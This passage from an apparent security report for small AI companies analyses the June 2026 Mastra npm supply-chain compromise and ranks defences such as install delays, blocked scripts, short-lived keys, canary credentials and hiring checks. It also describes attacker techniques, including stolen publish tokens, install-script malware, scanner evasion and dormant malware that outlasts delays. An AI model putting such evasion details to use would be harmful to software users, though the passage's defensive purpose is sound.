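The hackers published the malicious version of their lookalike date package at 01:01 UTC on 17 June 2026 and the first poisoned Mastra package at about 01:12. By 06:57 Mastra had dealt with every malicious version it had identified. The table shows when each defence would have taken effect. The results are inferred from how the attack worked, except the one for traffic limits, which comes from a test.

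| Defence | Who sets it up | When it would have acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing former contributors' rights | Mastra | Before the attack | Fails if the account belonged to a current employee |
| Publishing only from the build pipeline | Mastra | 01:12, when the hackers first used the stolen token | Works |
| Fixed versions in a lock file | Mastra's users | When choosing versions | Works only if the file predates the attack and the tool follows it strictly |
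| One-day delay for new releases | Mastra's users | When choosing versions | Works |
| Blocked installation scripts | Mastra's users | After the download, before the malware ran | Works |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Mastra's users | When the script contacted the hackers' server | Works in a vendor's test of one package |

The roof-counting company's engineer was starting a new project that night and so would not have had a lock file, which Corneci calls the deciding factor in who was exposed. Installing Mastra would have created a lock file that recorded the malicious version, and later installations would have fetched that version again for as long as it was available. Penligent points out that following a lock file strictly doesn't switch off installation scripts either. Fixing only the version of the main Mastra package might not have been enough, because it could still have accepted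 newer, poisoned versions of the packages it depends on.

A delay also protects new projects, because installation tools can ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Six hours would have been just enough here. Mastra couldn't withdraw six of the malicious versions, only mark them as deprecated, which displays a warning but doesn't block installation. By the next day this hardly mattered, because npm had removed the lookalike and Mastra had published newer, clean versions.

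A one-day delay would have protected even a company that had exempted Mastra from it. The malicious lookalike was minutes old and the harmless one eighteen hours old, so the delay would have blocked both and the installation would have stopped with an error.

As with Axios, a one-day delay would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM packages. Checking packages against a public list of known malware would have taken longer to help. OSV's *MAL-2026-5965* (2026), the entry for the main Mastra package in one such list, appeared at 03:11, about two hours after the first poisoned release.

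The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* says that waiting to install new package versions works because hackers have recently tried to steal as much as possible as quickly as possible, so researchers soon notice. A patient state-linked group could get around the delay by writing malware that does nothing for a month. A delay can also hold back an urgent security fix, and attackers tried to exploit one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of the advisory. npm now warns users when the delay blocks a fix and lets them exempt particular packages. If everyone waited, fewer victims would raise the alarm, but security companies scan new packages without waiting for anyone to install them.

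Blocking installation scripts would have stopped the Mastra malware from running, even once it was on the disk. Three weeks after the attack, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 blocks these scripts by default. The new version also blocks another route, in which a file of instructions for compiling code triggers the malware. According to Socket, attackers had already used this route to avoid scanners that look only for ordinary scripts.

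Some packages need their scripts, so developers can approve them individually. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* predicts that developers with deadlines will start approving scripts by reflex. Blocking npm's scripts also doesn't stop malware in a package's main code or in Python packages like LiteLLM.

pnpm, a free alternative to npm's installation tool, has blocked these scripts by default since January 2025 and added a default 24-hour delay in April 2026, according to the technology blogger Robert. Engineers who installed Mastra in June with the newest pnpm and its default settings should have had both protections, even if they knew nothing about them.

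#### Controlling who can publish

Mastra's genuine releases used trusted publishing, in which npm verifies a project's build pipeline and issues a short-lived credential for each release. If Mastra had also disabled ordinary publishing tokens before the attack, as it did afterwards, the stolen token would not have worked.

Each genuine release also carried provenance, a signed statement of which pipeline built it and from what source code. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* reports that the poisoned versions had none, and argues that users who required it would have rejected them all. Many harmless packages have no provenance, so requiring it everywhere would be impractical. A company could instead reject any new version that lacks provenance when earlier versions of the package had it.

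Attackers have since published malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten such versions of one package in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another such package in September. Provenance shows where a package came from, so it can't reveal that someone has taken over the pipeline or added malicious code to the source.

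Removing former contributors' publishing rights is sensible, but it would not have helped Mastra if the hijacked account belonged to a current employee, as the company says. A better rule is to remove publishing rights unused for three months, whoever holds them. That would have covered the hijacked account, but someone has to do it, because npm doesn't cancel unused rights automatically.

### Limiting what a thief can do with a key

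Some attackers will get past these defences, and they will then usually look for keys. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how a leaked key that nobody had revoked led to a malicious release on PyPI. The attackers used the key to steal GitHub tokens, and their release stole more credentials and installed a backdoor.

A key that expires after an hour would have given those attackers much less time. The roof-counting company can set up its pipeline to request a new cloud key for each job instead of storing a permanent one. Short-lived keys work best against malware that copies keys once and sends them away, as the LiteLLM malware did in March. They help less against a trojan that stays on an engineer's laptop, because it can collect each new key as it arrives.

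Narrow permissions limit the damage someone can do with a stolen key while it still works. The storm-damage assistant needs to look up only one town at a time, so its key shouldn't allow anyone to download the whole database of insured buildings. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's email reached it through an old test program that had far broader permissions than a test needed.

Signing the app on a separate machine would have helped OpenAI in the Axios attack, when the malware ran in a job that had access to the company's signing certificate. If one machine installs packages and builds the app, and another holds the certificate and signs the app, malware on the first machine can't copy the certificate. The malware could still alter the app, so the company would also need to check the app before signing it.

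Likhith and colleagues at StepSecurity tested limits on outgoing traffic against the Mastra attack. They installed a poisoned Mastra package in a build pipeline that could contact only approved addresses. The installation script ran, but StepSecurity's product blocked its connection to the hackers' server, so the second program never arrived. This was a single test of the company's own product. Such limits suit a pipeline, which contacts the same few addresses every day, better than a laptop used to browse the web. They might also miss hackers who send instructions through a trusted service, as TA415 did with Google Calendar.

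A company can use logs to find out which keys to replace and whether large files left its network, though logs don't stop an intruder. It should keep them for at least a year, because intruders like the BRICKSTORM hackers can stay hidden that long. It should also store them in a separate account, because an intruder with full control of a server can delete the logs on it.

Planted canary credentials can give a much earlier warning. The engineer could put a fake cloud key in a configuration file on every laptop and in the code repository, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Free services make such keys in minutes. The Dragos study is strong evidence that thieves try them. A spy who reads the source code without trying the keys would not set off the alert.

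### Checking new employees

The scheme that reached the Californian defence contractor used real Americans' identities, so an applicant could have passed a check of the name and identity number alone. Sending the laptop to the address on the application wouldn't have helped either if an accomplice was there to receive it.

Meeting the new employee in person before handing over the laptop would be harder to defeat. The workers were abroad, and an accomplice who came instead would have to look like the person in the video interviews and answer technical questions. The company could also phone former employers on numbers it found itself. It should do this for everyone it hires, because singling out applicants by accent or nationality would be unfair and miss a worker using a convincing American identity.

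Staged access means giving a new engineer a small part of the code at first, and cloud keys and customer data later. Waiting isn't enough by itself, because the fake employees in the Georgia case allegedly took the time to earn their employers' trust before abusing it. Requiring a second person to approve each code change might have stopped the one who altered smart contracts, unless the second person was an accomplice. These conclusions are drawn from court cases, because nobody seems to have published a test of hiring checks against these workers.

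### What should a ten-person company do first?

The ranking and effort estimates below are judgements. The ranking favours measures that are quick to set up and would have stopped documented attacks. Basic hardware keys have sold for about $30 each in recent years, so two for each of ten employees would cost about $600. Passkeys on existing phones and laptops are free.

| Rank | Measure | Cost | Effort | Attack routes |
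|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock files, a delay of one to three days, and blocked installation scripts | Free | An afternoon | Closes most of the poisoned-package route |
| 2 | Passkeys, with weaker logins switched off | Free to $600 | A day | Closes fake login pages and password guessing |
| 3 | Short-lived keys with narrow permissions | Staff time | A week, then upkeep | Limits the damage from every route |
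| 4 | A login on every tool, and prompt updates for anything on the internet | Staff time | A day, then upkeep | Closes open AI tools and known software flaws |
| 5 | A spare computer for strangers' files and code | A few hundred dollars | An hour, then a habit | Narrows malicious attachments and coding tests |
| 6 | Canary credentials and a year of logs | A little storage | Half a day | Closes none, but can reveal intruders from any route |
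| 7 | In-person meetings and staged access | Travel | A day or two for each hire | Narrows fake employees |
| 8 | Limits on outgoing traffic from the pipeline | Varies | Several days, then upkeep | Narrows poisoned packages and theft of data |

The first six defences would take one engineer less than two weeks to set up. Narrow, short-lived keys help against the most attack routes and would come first if they were easier to introduce. Package settings come first partly because the same hackers keep attacking through packages. *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked four such attacks to this North Korean group.

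A company about to hire remote engineers should move the hiring checks to the top of the list, and one that has left Langflow or Ray open to the internet should fix that today.

### What one company can't do alone

Even with all eight measures, a ten-person company could not reliably keep out a leading state determined to steal its model. It also cannot inspect the hundreds of packages that arrive with one installation, or the servers it rents. Intelligence agencies may know that hackers are interested in the company, but its founder probably has no clearance to read the agencies' reports.

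Package registries can help the most companies for the least effort, because one change to a default setting protects everyone who upgrades. From around January 2027, GitHub, which owns npm, plans to require a person to approve each release submitted with a token that skips multifactor authentication. In the Mastra attack, this would have left the poisoned packages waiting for approval. The main objection is that such changes come late and inconvenience volunteer maintainers. npm blocked installation scripts eighteen months after pnpm did, and Robert notes that npm's delay for new releases is still off by default.

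A cloud provider can notice when someone uses a key from an unfamiliar country, or restrict a key that an engineer has accidentally published. It sees attacks on thousands of customers, so it can recognise a pattern that one company would miss. But relying on one provider concentrates risk. The Entra ID flaw, for example, exposed almost every company's tenant. Providers may also charge extra for detailed logs, which the smallest customers are least likely to buy.

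Investors could pay for expertise that none of their companies can afford alone. If a security specialist cost $200,000 a year, to invent a figure, twenty start-ups could share one for $10,000 each. The specialist would then have two or three weeks a year for each company, and hackers would want any login that worked at all twenty. Murky Panda got into a victim's network through a Microsoft reseller with this sort of access. It would be safer for the specialist to give advice without having access to the companies' systems.

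Large customers have more influence than investors over a company's daily practice because they can refuse to buy. An insurer, for example, could require the roof-counting company to use passkeys and warn it about attacks on other suppliers. But each customer usually sends a long questionnaire instead, and an engineer who spends a week answering five of them could have used that time to introduce short-lived keys. Customers could agree on one short list of questions and accept the same answers.

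Only governments can turn secret intelligence into warnings. They don't have to reveal how they know, since a warning such as "replace your cloud keys tonight" is useful without an explanation. Even a brief tip can help, as OpenAI found with the SweetSpecter emails. A start-up may be harder to warn because an intelligence agency may not know it exists or whom to call. Agencies also hesitate when a warning could show the hackers that someone is watching them, and some founders would rather not give a government a closer look at their systems. Warnings are more likely to reach a company that publishes a security contact address and has somebody read it every day.
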